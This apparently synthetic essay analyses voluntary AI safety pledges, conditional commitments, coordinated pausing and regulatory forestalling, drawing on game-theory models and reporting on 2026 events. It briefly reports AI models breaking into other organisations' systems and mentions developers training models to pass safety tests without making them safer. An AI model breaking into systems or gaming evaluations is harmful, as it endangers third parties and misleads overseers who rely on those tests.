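# Voluntary commitments by AI developers and their effects on rivals and regulators

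## What counts as a voluntary commitment, and how its effects can be known

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by an AI developer about its own future conduct that no statute requires. A developer might promise to test a model before releasing it, to withhold one that could help someone build a biological weapon, or to delay training until its security improves. The best-known pledges come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that US states have so far led on AI regulation while Washington debates federal rules. Pledges cover some of the conduct that a federal statute might.

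A pledge restricts only the company that makes it, so any wider effect depends on how others respond. Rivals may adopt the same limit or get ahead while the company holds back. Legislators may copy the text into a bill or decide that they no longer need one.

### Commitments, forecasts and reports

A voluntary commitment is a public statement by an AI developer about its own future conduct, where the law does not already require that conduct. Most statements that don't qualify are excluded because they are not about the developer's own future conduct.

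Anthropic's safety framework contains both commitments and forecasts, sometimes only a few lines apart. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve on" its present protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. This is a commitment, which Anthropic would break if it let those protections lapse. A few lines later, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but does not guarantee it. This is a forecast, which could turn out to be wrong without Anthropic having broken a commitment.

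Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is harder to classify. It lists aims for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). The company describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments", but it does commit to grading its progress publicly.

Descriptions of current practice also fall outside the definition. A developer that reports testing every model with outside experts gives the public useful information, but it can stop next month without breaking a promise. A pause that is over before the developer announces it is not a commitment either. If a company discloses in June that it halted training for two weeks in May, it is too late for rivals to respond during the halt or for anyone to hold the company to it. Observers may infer that the company would pause again, but it has not promised to.

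Some announcements are partly commitments and partly reports of what a developer has already done. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Anthropic's statement of 30 November 2026 about a delay of at least six weeks "from November to January". Because the statement came on the last day of November, it reported the November part of the delay and was a commitment only for the rest.

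A pledge can stop being voluntary without changing, because a new statute may require what the company had promised. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its statutory duties, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. This makes its voluntary promises easier to identify than they would be in a combined document.

### Forms

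A **unilateral declaration** is a commitment that one developer makes alone, without a promise in return. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic took this step "voluntarily and unilaterally".

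A **conditional commitment** holds only under a stated condition, usually that rivals do the same. Anthropic's framework includes "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it will keep to its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Williams and Freund explain that under older versions of the policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors fell short. Since the February 2026 revision, it starts from a lower level and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. A developer that cannot tell what its rivals are doing therefore ends up with strict safeguards under the old rule and weaker ones under the new. The difficulty of knowing what rivals are doing is why proposals for a collective pause tend to include inspection. Fudan University describes one in which laboratories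 in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification.

A **negotiated pledge** is a commitment that several companies make at a government's request. In the standard example, seven companies made promises on testing, security and labelling to the Biden administration in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these promises.

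Companies can also write a **joint code** among themselves. In February 2024, for example, twenty technology firms signed an accord in Munich against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections.

Real documents mix these forms. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is a negotiated pledge, but it also contains what amounts to a promise to write a joint code later. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards.

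### Chronology

- **June 2018:** Google publishes its AI principles, with a list of applications that it will not pursue.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI holds back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, citing the risk of misuse.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make their pledges to the White House.
- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise, around the AI summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
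- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) takes effect, without the earlier promise to pause.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and six executives sign the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic announces that it has delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and most computationally expensive stage in building it) until at least January.

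### What an effect would look like

Observers are people who form expectations about a developer without competing with it or governing it, such as investors, employees, forecasters and journalists. A commitment affects them when it changes their forecasts. If an analyst puts the chance of a new model by March at 60 percent, then lowers it to 35 percent after reading a pledge to delay, the pledge has affected her whether or not the developer keeps it. If she had already expected the delay, the pledge would have changed her forecast very little.

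Something similar happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Others had read the promise as binding and complained that Anthropic had let them believe it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company had bound itself in advance, although it had always been able to revise the policy. A study of observers therefore has to measure what they thought was promised, which may differ from the text.

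Rivals can copy a limit or exploit it. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. Copying is easy to count but also easy to overrate, because a company can adopt the format of a policy and leave out the part that would require it to give something up. A rival exploits a limit when it uses the other firm's restraint to win customers or catch up technically. Anthropic gives this danger as its reason for no longer promising certain safeguards unconditionally. It argues that if one developer paused and the rest went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet.

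Amodei argues that the pull toward responsible practices is stronger than people think. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This account could be checked against hiring records and the dates of rivals' policy changes. So far it rests on his own recollection, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in the answer. He also doesn't say how many practices no rival adopted. Companies may also copy each other's retreats. Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reporting duties that came with it.

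A pledge could affect regulation by making a law arrive sooner, supplying some of its content, or making it weaker or less likely to pass. Making a commitment that has this last effect is called forestalling regulation. Borrowed content is the easiest effect to document because the texts can be compared, and Williams and Freund name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that built on company frameworks. Some developers ask governments to build on their commitments in this way. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, for example, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans of more than 16 companies and called on governments to enforce their transparency.

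A single pledge can both speed up regulation and weaken it, because a legislature that works from a company's text may finish sooner but ask for less than if it had started from scratch. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the 2026 accord, while the accord itself left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Researchers could therefore use the same event to look for either forestalled regulation or a model for law.

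### Why effects are hard to establish

Each effect in this list is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the pledge, and we can observe only the first.

In a hypothetical case, two AI developers, Arden and Brook, promise in March not to publish the model weights of any system that fails a biosecurity test. (Model weights are the numbers that encode a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) In June the legislature passes a law with the same rule, to take effect two years later. By the following March, Arden and Brook have not published the weights of any system that fails the test. A third developer, Corran, made no promise and has published the weights of three such systems. These facts do not establish that the pledge restrained Arden and Brook, that Arden's example led Brook to join, or that the two firms influenced the legislature, though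 they suggest all three.

Suppose that Arden and Brook never meant to publish weights at all. They earn their money by selling access to their models and would lose it if anyone could run a copy. Corran makes its living by advising clients who run open models themselves. The comparison between a firm that signed and the firm that did not then breaks down as follows:

*observed difference = effect of the pledge + difference that would have existed anyway*

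*−3 = 0 + (−3)*

Selection makes a pledge look more effective than it is when the firms that sign are the ones that would have behaved well without it. It can also make a useful pledge look harmful, when a company with a bad record signs to repair its reputation. The terms of a pledge can also require little of the companies that sign. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that where the 2023 pledges mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A signatory could therefore keep those promises without changing any product it already sold.

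The signatories also change from one pledge to the next. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023. The Hindustan Times reported that Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign. Anyone who later compares the companies that signed that accord with those that didn't will need to know why they made different choices.

The best way to tell whether a promise changed a firm's behavior is to see evidence of what the firm planned beforehand, but outsiders rarely have it. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would bring out a whistleblower. That is a reason to believe the delay is real, but it doesn't show how long the gap in pretraining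 would have been anyway.

In another version of the example, Arden and Brook were both willing to publish their models' weights until February, when criminals used another company's published model in an attack. Within days, both boards asked their lawyers to draft a rule. Arden's lawyers finished on 4 March and Brook's on 20 March. Brook appears to have followed Arden, but it would have announced the same limit when it did even if Arden had never existed. The attack is a common cause of both limits, and dated drafts would reveal this. Similar wording would not prove that Brook copied Arden, since both firms may have used the same insurer's template.

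KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The White House accord followed, and then Anthropic's delay. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz reported. The order of publication that day is consistent with imitation, but also with both companies responding to the summer's events. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. His denial covers a particular breach at Anthropic, or a credible fear of one, but not the general alarm that every frontier developer shared by then.

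The prospect of the June law may have caused the pledge, even though the pledge came first. Suppose the bill had left committee in January with the biosecurity rule already in it and enough votes to pass, and Arden and Brook had read it and adopted the rule in March to get some credit for what they would soon have to do. It is just as easy to wrongly blame a pledge for a bill's failure. If the bill had never had enough votes and had failed in June, critics would have accused the two companies of forestalling it.

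This doubt applies to the 2023 pledges. When the White House announced them, it said that it was already developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. It issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, 101 days later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies had agreed to keep their promises until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, so the parties expected rules to follow. The timing therefore gives little evidence of whether the pledges hastened the order, shaped it or made no difference. Better evidence would be a draft of the order from before July, or a passage in the order that could only have come from the companies' text.

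More data would normally help with these problems, but little exists. Williams and Freund count only a dozen companies with safety frameworks, and these companies watch one another closely, which makes the usual comparison between firms that signed and firms that did not unreliable. Suppose two firms, Arden and Corran, would each publish two risky models a year without any pledge. Arden signs and publishes one. Corran picks up the customers Arden has disappointed and publishes three. Comparing the two firms shows a gap of two models, but the pledge reduced Arden's output by only one, and the total number of risky models remains four.

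## Theory: when a promise without legal force changes what rivals and regulators do

A formal model can show what a pledge would change if companies had certain aims, but not whether real companies have those aims. It is still useful because the same promise can have opposite effects in two races that look the same to an outsider, and working through the numbers shows which facts about the companies matter.

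### One-sided promises

Suppose that Arden and Brook, the two hypothetical developers, each choose between going Slow, with thorough testing, and going Fast. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is overall for each company, with Arden's payoff first.

| | Brook goes Slow | Brook goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden goes Slow** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
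| **Arden goes Fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Brook goes Slow, Arden gets 8 from going Fast and 6 from going Slow. If Brook goes Fast, Arden gets 3 from going Fast and 1 from going Slow. Fast is better by 2 in both cases, so Arden goes Fast whatever it expects Brook to do. Brook reasons the same way, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6 by both going Slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

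If Arden unilaterally declares that it will go Slow, and it cannot back out, Brook still does better by going Fast. Arden's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and Brook's rises from 3 to 8, so the pledge mainly benefits Brook. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason for dropping the company's promise to pause. He told TIME, in remarks quoted by The Next Web, that he didn't feel unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Arden can back out, the declaration changes nothing, because Brook knows Arden will still go Fast.

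A penalty for breaking the pledge can change the outcome. Suppose both companies promise to go Slow, and each would lose 3 points if it went Fast anyway. Against a slow rival, going Fast yields 5 and going Slow yields 6. Against a fast rival, going Fast yields 0 and going Slow yields 1. Both companies therefore go Slow, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, because a company gains 2 by breaking the pledge. The penalty could come from a contract, from customers who leave or from researchers who resign in protest, but it has to apply to both companies. If only Arden faces it, Arden goes Slow and gets 1, while Brook goes Fast and gets 8.

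### Promises to match a rival

Arden can protect itself with a conditional commitment. It promises to stay slow for as long as Brook does, and to speed up once it finds out that Brook has cheated. Spread the payoffs evenly over a year, and let *d* be the share of the year during which cheating goes unseen. If Brook cheats from the first day, it earns at the rate of 8 until Arden notices and at the rate of 3 from then on:

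*8d + 3(1 − d) = 3 + 5d*

Brook would earn 6 by staying slow, so cheating is better for Brook only if 3 + 5*d* is greater than 6. That requires *d* to be greater than 0.6 years, so Brook would have to hide its cheating for more than seven months. If Arden would find out after three months, cheating would earn Brook 4.25, and it would do better to keep its word.

The condition also limits Arden's loss if Brook cheats. If Arden notices after three months, it ends the year with 2.5 points, half a point less than if both companies had raced from the start. With an unconditional promise, the loss would have been 2 points.

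Faster detection therefore makes a matching promise stronger, even without an added penalty. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed several ways to speed up detection, including outside audits and precise measurement of a project's computing power. They argued that developers face more pressure to cut corners on safety when they can't check one another's claims. In this example, an auditor who reported on Brook's training runs every three months would be enough to keep Brook slow.

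Arden also has a motive to cheat, since it could get 8 by going Fast while Brook waited. Brook therefore has to make the same conditional promise and be able to watch Arden. The 60 percent rule applies to a company that cheats all year, but a company that knows the arrangement ends on 31 December can behave well until October and then cheat for three months, too late for anyone to respond. It would earn 6.5 for the year instead of 6. Matching promises are therefore more stable when nobody knows exactly when they will end.

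### When an announcement is enough

Going Fast alone might be less attractive than in the first table. Arden's managers might fear an accident, or expect that both companies could charge more in a calmer market. Suppose that sharing a slow market is worth 8 to each company and going Fast alone is worth only 6.

| | Brook goes Slow | Brook goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden goes Slow** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
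| **Arden goes Fast** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. Arden's best choice now depends on *p*, the chance it gives to Brook going Slow:

*Slow: 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p*

*Fast: 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p*

Slow is better when 4*p* is greater than 2, so Arden should go Slow if it thinks Brook is more likely than not to do the same. At 40 percent, Slow is worth 3.8 and Fast 4.2. If Brook announces that it will go Slow and this raises Arden's estimate to 60 percent, Slow is worth 5.2 and Fast 4.8, so Arden changes its plans without any payment or threat. Brook then has a good reason to do what it announced, because when Arden goes Slow, Brook gets 8 from Slow and 6 from Fast.

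Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarises the classic analysis, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, as showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer together. In the prisoner's dilemma, every company wants its rival to go Slow and intends to go Fast itself, so a promise of restraint gives the listener no information.

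Even in the assurance game, Arden's and Brook's interests don't match perfectly. If Brook distrusts Arden and has already decided to go Fast, it still prefers that Arden go Slow, because it then gets 6 instead of 3. Brook therefore has a reason to announce restraint that it doesn't intend. The announcement can't prove what Brook will do, and it helps only if Arden thinks Brook expects to be believed, since Brook's best choice is to go Slow when it expects Arden to believe it.

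It's hard to tell from outside which game real developers are playing. Kaplan's remark fits both, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would go Fast whatever its rivals did, and a company with the assurance payoffs would also go Fast if it thought its rivals' restraint unlikely. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to adopt better practices while others do without them, and that signals of good intent could start a positive feedback loop. Such a loop could start in the assurance game, where one company's announcement could push a second over the 50 percent mark and the second's conduct could then reassure a third, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

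### Making a promise costly to fake

Suppose Arden has the assurance payoffs but doesn't know Brook's. Brook might be a restrained company with the same payoffs, or an opportunist that would get 8 by going Fast alone. Arden wants some evidence of which it is before slowing down.

Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem between states since the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling argued that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to be believed. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by arranging to face a penalty later if the promise turns out to be false. The usual example of tying hands is a public vow that would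 embarrass the leader at home if he broke it.

In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classed AI developers' public commitments to test models as tied hands and their large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It added two kinds of costly signal. Installment costs, such as continuing checks on an AI system, fall due over time. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can recover them later depending on how it acts. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

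In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The payoffs for Arden and Brook give a separate reason to prefer tied hands. Without reassurance, both companies will go Fast and get 3 each. If Brook convinces Arden to go Slow, Brook gets 8, whether it is restrained and also goes Slow or is an opportunist and goes Fast. Either kind of Brook would gain 5 from being believed and would be willing to spend 4 on an impressive testing centre, so Arden would learn nothing from seeing it built.

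A penalty of 3 for going Fast after promising not to works better. It doesn't affect a restrained Brook, which meant to go Slow anyway. An opportunistic Brook's payoff from cheating falls from 8 to 5, less than the 6 it would get by keeping the promise. Arden can therefore safely go Slow without knowing which kind of company Brook is.

Many real actions sink costs and tie hands at once. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, but also becomes more likely to win if war comes. When he put both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again. Similarly, a developer that hires two hundred safety researchers has spent money it won't get back and taken on people who may leave and talk to journalists if it breaks its word. The risk of exposure may reassure a rival more than the spending does, but an observer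 can't assume that an expensive action proves good intentions.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further weaknesses of tied hands. The paper is about the United States trying to convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both weaknesses can affect a company. One, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial by the time it matters, because AI has greatly increased what the promiser could gain by breaking its word. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if going Fast alone became worth 80 instead of 8, the penalty would have to exceed 74.

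A second problem, type shift, is that even a sincere signal can go out of date because the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. A company's board can replace its chief executive at short notice, and the successor may have different priorities.

The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on whether the audience wants to punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. An AI developer's customers might also forgive a broken pledge if it brought them a better model sooner.

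### How a lead limits a promise

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which teams can choose among more than two speeds. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number for how much it minds losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

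Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.2. The runner-up can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's. It has to decide whether winning with that extra risk is better than letting the leader win:

*value of overtaking = leader's safety − lead*

*value of letting the leader win = leader's safety × (1 − enmity)*

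Overtaking is better for the runner-up when the leader's safety is greater than the lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is 0.5. With an enmity of 1, where the runner-up thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the most it can choose is 0.2.

Armstrong and his co-authors did not model pledges, but their formula implies that a pledge can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader binds itself to a safety level of 0.6 when the enmity is 0.4. The runner-up can overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.36 it would get by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster then rises from 50 percent to about 60 percent, because the leader promised more safety than its lead allowed. A promise of 0.5 would not have raised the risk. This gives some support for commitments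 that become stricter when a developer has a clear lead, such as those in Anthropic's revised framework.

The three philosophers also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This is compatible with the case for audits, because the two arguments concern different information. Arden's matching promise works only if Arden can learn whether Brook is keeping its word. The extra danger comes from Brook learning how close it is to winning. An auditor helps by reporting that Arden has passed its tests, but may increase the danger by also revealing that Arden is only a month ahead.

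The model makes the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, safety always slows development, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. If several developers can share a market, as they do now, the runner-up has less to gain from rushing recklessly to finish first.

### Promises among many competitors

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team works out its best move. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead uses evolutionary game theory. It simulates a population of 100 competitors who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The two in each pair race through many steps of development toward a large prize. A safe competitor gives up a little of its payoff at every step and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one gives up nothing and in the main examples moves 1.5 times as fast,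 but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

The kind of game the competitors are in depends on the size of the risk. If we ignore the small sums they earn along the way, two safe competitors get half a prize each, worth 0.5. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A competitor that goes unsafe against a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but has a 40 percent chance of keeping it, which is worth 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Each is therefore tempted to go unsafe, but if both do, each gets only 0.3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

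Han and colleagues divide the risks into three zones. At this speed, both competitors do better by taking the risk when it is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, safe conduct prevails without intervention. In between, both would do better if they both acted safely, but competitors who copy what succeeds drift toward unsafe conduct.

The middle zone contains two games, though Han and colleagues don't separate them. At a risk of 75 percent, going unsafe against a safe rival is worth about 0.38, less than the 0.5 from staying safe. If both go unsafe, each gets about 0.19, and a safe competitor facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing. This is an assurance game, in which safety is the better choice if the rival is more than 60 percent likely to stay safe. A plain announcement could help there, but it would do nothing in the other game, which applies when the risk is 60 percent. An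 industry could move into the assurance game just because people came to believe that its technology was more dangerous.

Han and colleagues then let competitors agree to be safe before each race. They allow five strategies:

- join the agreement and keep it, but leave the punishing of cheats to others;
- stay out of agreements, but act safely anyway;
- join the agreement and cheat;
- stay out, and take risks openly;
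- join, keep the agreement and punish a partner who cheats.

Punishment slows a competitor that breaks an agreement. It also slows the punisher, slightly in some simulations and by the same amount in others. Competitors that honour agreements do so only with partners who have joined, and act unsafely against anyone who stays out. An open risk-taker can therefore no longer profit from a rival's caution.

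When the risk is low, competitors who openly take risks come to dominate the population. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the middle zone, and competitors who are safe without any agreement take over as the risk rises further. Han and colleagues compared this with simulations in which competitors could punish any unsafe conduct, whether or not the offender had promised anything. When punishers lost little by punishing, they suppressed risk-taking even where both competitors would have gained from it. When they lost a lot, too much unsafe conduct remained in the middle zone. Agreements reduced both problems, and the results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

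Voluntary agreements do better here mainly because they don't require anyone to know the risk in advance. A regulator who could measure the risk accurately could limit punishment to unsafe conduct in the middle zone, but Han and colleagues argue that regulators usually can't measure it accurately while a technology is new.

Han and colleagues' conclusion depends on whose losses count. In their model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. A 20 percent chance of disaster may be a good bet for two companies competing for a huge prize but a terrible one for people who would suffer the disaster without sharing the prize. Some of what the model treats as over-regulation would look sensible if it included those people.

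Agreements in the model are also only partly voluntary, because companies are free to stay out but can be punished for breaking an agreement once they join. Most AI pledges include no such punishment, and a company can't lawfully sabotage a competitor's research to slow it down. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's reputation, or legal contracts, as alternatives. Frontier developers are also few, and each plans with the others in mind, so a model population of 100 that learns by imitation may be a poor guide to how they behave.

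### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, turned the idea of a conditional commitment into a procedure for frontier developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and stops publishing related research.
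3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model and investigates what went wrong, and developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

The consequences for a developer that refuses to stop depend on which of four versions of the procedure the industry adopts. In the weakest, only public pressure and whistleblowers hold the developer to it. In the second, developers sign a contract with financial penalties. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models, tells the other developers when a model fails and decides when work can resume. In the fourth, the law requires all this and a regulator enforces it. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually bind developers, but see the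 shared auditor as close to the best balance between usefulness and what companies might accept.

The payoffs described earlier help explain why Alaga and Schuett prefer an auditor to a contract. A contract sets a penalty, but they point out that courts often can't force a company to do what it agreed to, so the company may pay the fine and carry on. They suggest tying penalties to revenue, which would also help with the power shift problem because the fine would grow with the profits from cheating. An auditor with access to the models detects cheating sooner.

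Companies could also abuse the procedure. A developer in the lead could raise a false alarm to keep its rivals where they are, and one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers, arguing that faking a failed test would require several teams to cooperate. Conversely, developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer.

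Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues note that American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for conduct that restricts competition. Companies could reduce the legal risk by each committing to pause without discussing it, or by communicating only through an auditor, but it's hard to make a conditional promise to a rival you can't talk to.

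Some developers may never join. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that a pause in the United States would let Chinese companies catch up, partly because American export controls limited their access to advanced chips and partly because any pause would be short. Anyone planning a pause now would have to recheck those assumptions. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of their scheme.

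### Pledges that forestall a law

When an AI developer decides what to promise, it can take into account how legislators and regulators will react. Suppose a proposed law would cost a company 10 and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the company's expected cost is 5. If a pledge costs 3 and reduces the chance of the law to 10 percent, the expected cost falls to 4, made up of 3 for the pledge and an expected 1 from the law. The pledge is worth making even if the company doesn't care about the harm the law is meant to prevent. A pledge that costs 3 is worth making whenever it brings the chance of the law below 20 percent.

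The public might gain or lose from this. Say the law would prevent 20 units of harm, and the pledge would prevent 6 if there is no law. Without the pledge, the expected harm prevented is 10. With it, the figure is:

*(0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × 20) = 7.4*

If the pledge would prevent 12 units instead, the figure rises to 12.8.

| | No pledge | Weak pledge | Strong pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the law** | 50% | 10% | 10% |
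| **Company's expected cost** | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Expected harm prevented** | 10 | 7.4 | 12.8 |

The public is better off if the pledge prevents more than about 8.9 units. If both pledges satisfy legislators equally well and cost the company 3, the company has no financial reason to choose the stronger one, and if the stronger one costs more, the company has a reason to choose the weaker. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether legislators can tell the two pledges apart.

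A pledge can also backfire on the company. If legislators take it as proof that the limit is practical, and the chance that the law passes rises to 60 percent, the company's expected cost rises to 9. Even the weak pledge then raises the expected harm prevented to 14.4.

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli examined a negotiated version of this choice in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement, and if they can't agree, the legislature may impose a law. With the numbers above, the firm would accept any agreement that cost it less than 5 and removed the threat completely. If the chance of a law were only 10 percent, it would accept a cost of at most 1. Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement could be better or worse for the environment than relying on legislation, depending on how strong the threat was and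 who had more bargaining power. A government with little prospect of passing a law should therefore expect weak pledges.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model with three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which the firms would lobby to weaken. Finally, the firms compete to sell their products.

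Firms have an advantage because political action is costly for consumers. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers, but they would have to spend 4 to get it. Voluntary cuts worth 6 would leave them just as well off. If firms offer slightly more than that, consumers won't campaign for the law, even though they end up with less protection than it would have given them. If organising is so expensive that consumers would never try, firms don't need to offer anything. If it is very cheap, preventing a campaign may cost firms so much that they would rather risk the law. Voluntary cuts are therefore most likely when the cost of organising is between these extremes.

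Maxwell and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion than the weak pledge above would suggest. In their model, under certain conditions on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, consumers who accept voluntary cuts are better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had lobbied for a law. This is because early cuts also make lobbying more attractive. Consumers who still lobbied would spend less and end up with more total protection than if the firms had done nothing, so they forgo lobbying only if the voluntary cuts alone leave them at least as well off. Maxwell and colleagues warn against subsidising consumer groups too generously, because firms might then stop making voluntary cuts.

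That result requires consumers to know exactly what they are getting and firms to deliver it. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding, for example because a firm has built them into its production equipment. An AI developer, however, can usually revise a policy whenever it likes. If the public gives up on a law in return for a pledge and the developer later withdraws it, the public may have to start a new campaign. Observers who misread what a developer promised, as some did with Anthropic's promise to pause, could also accept a bad bargain.

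#### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on 17 toxic chemicals in the United States by checking whether releases were lower in states where firms had more reason to fear regulation. In the working-paper version (1998), they describe these chemicals as unregulated at the time, yet total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

They measured the threat by each state's membership per person in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and compared it with toxic releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they replaced the actual figure with one predicted from other facts about each state, including education and voting patterns. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases. Emission rates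 also converged over the period, as the dirtier states cleaned up more, with Montana the only exception.

This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves more when they feel threatened, but it is weaker evidence that the threat caused the restraint. Education and voting patterns might also affect pollution through what customers want or how strictly officials enforce existing rules. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions another proposed explanation for voluntary environmental measures, that cutting pollution sometimes cuts costs. Firms also had to start publishing their pollution figures in 1987, and there are no earlier figures for comparison.

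The test also covers only the first half of the theory, that a threat of law produces restraint. The second half is that restraint then makes a law less likely. Survey experiments approach this by asking people about their support for regulation after they read about a pledge.

### Pledges that lead to a law

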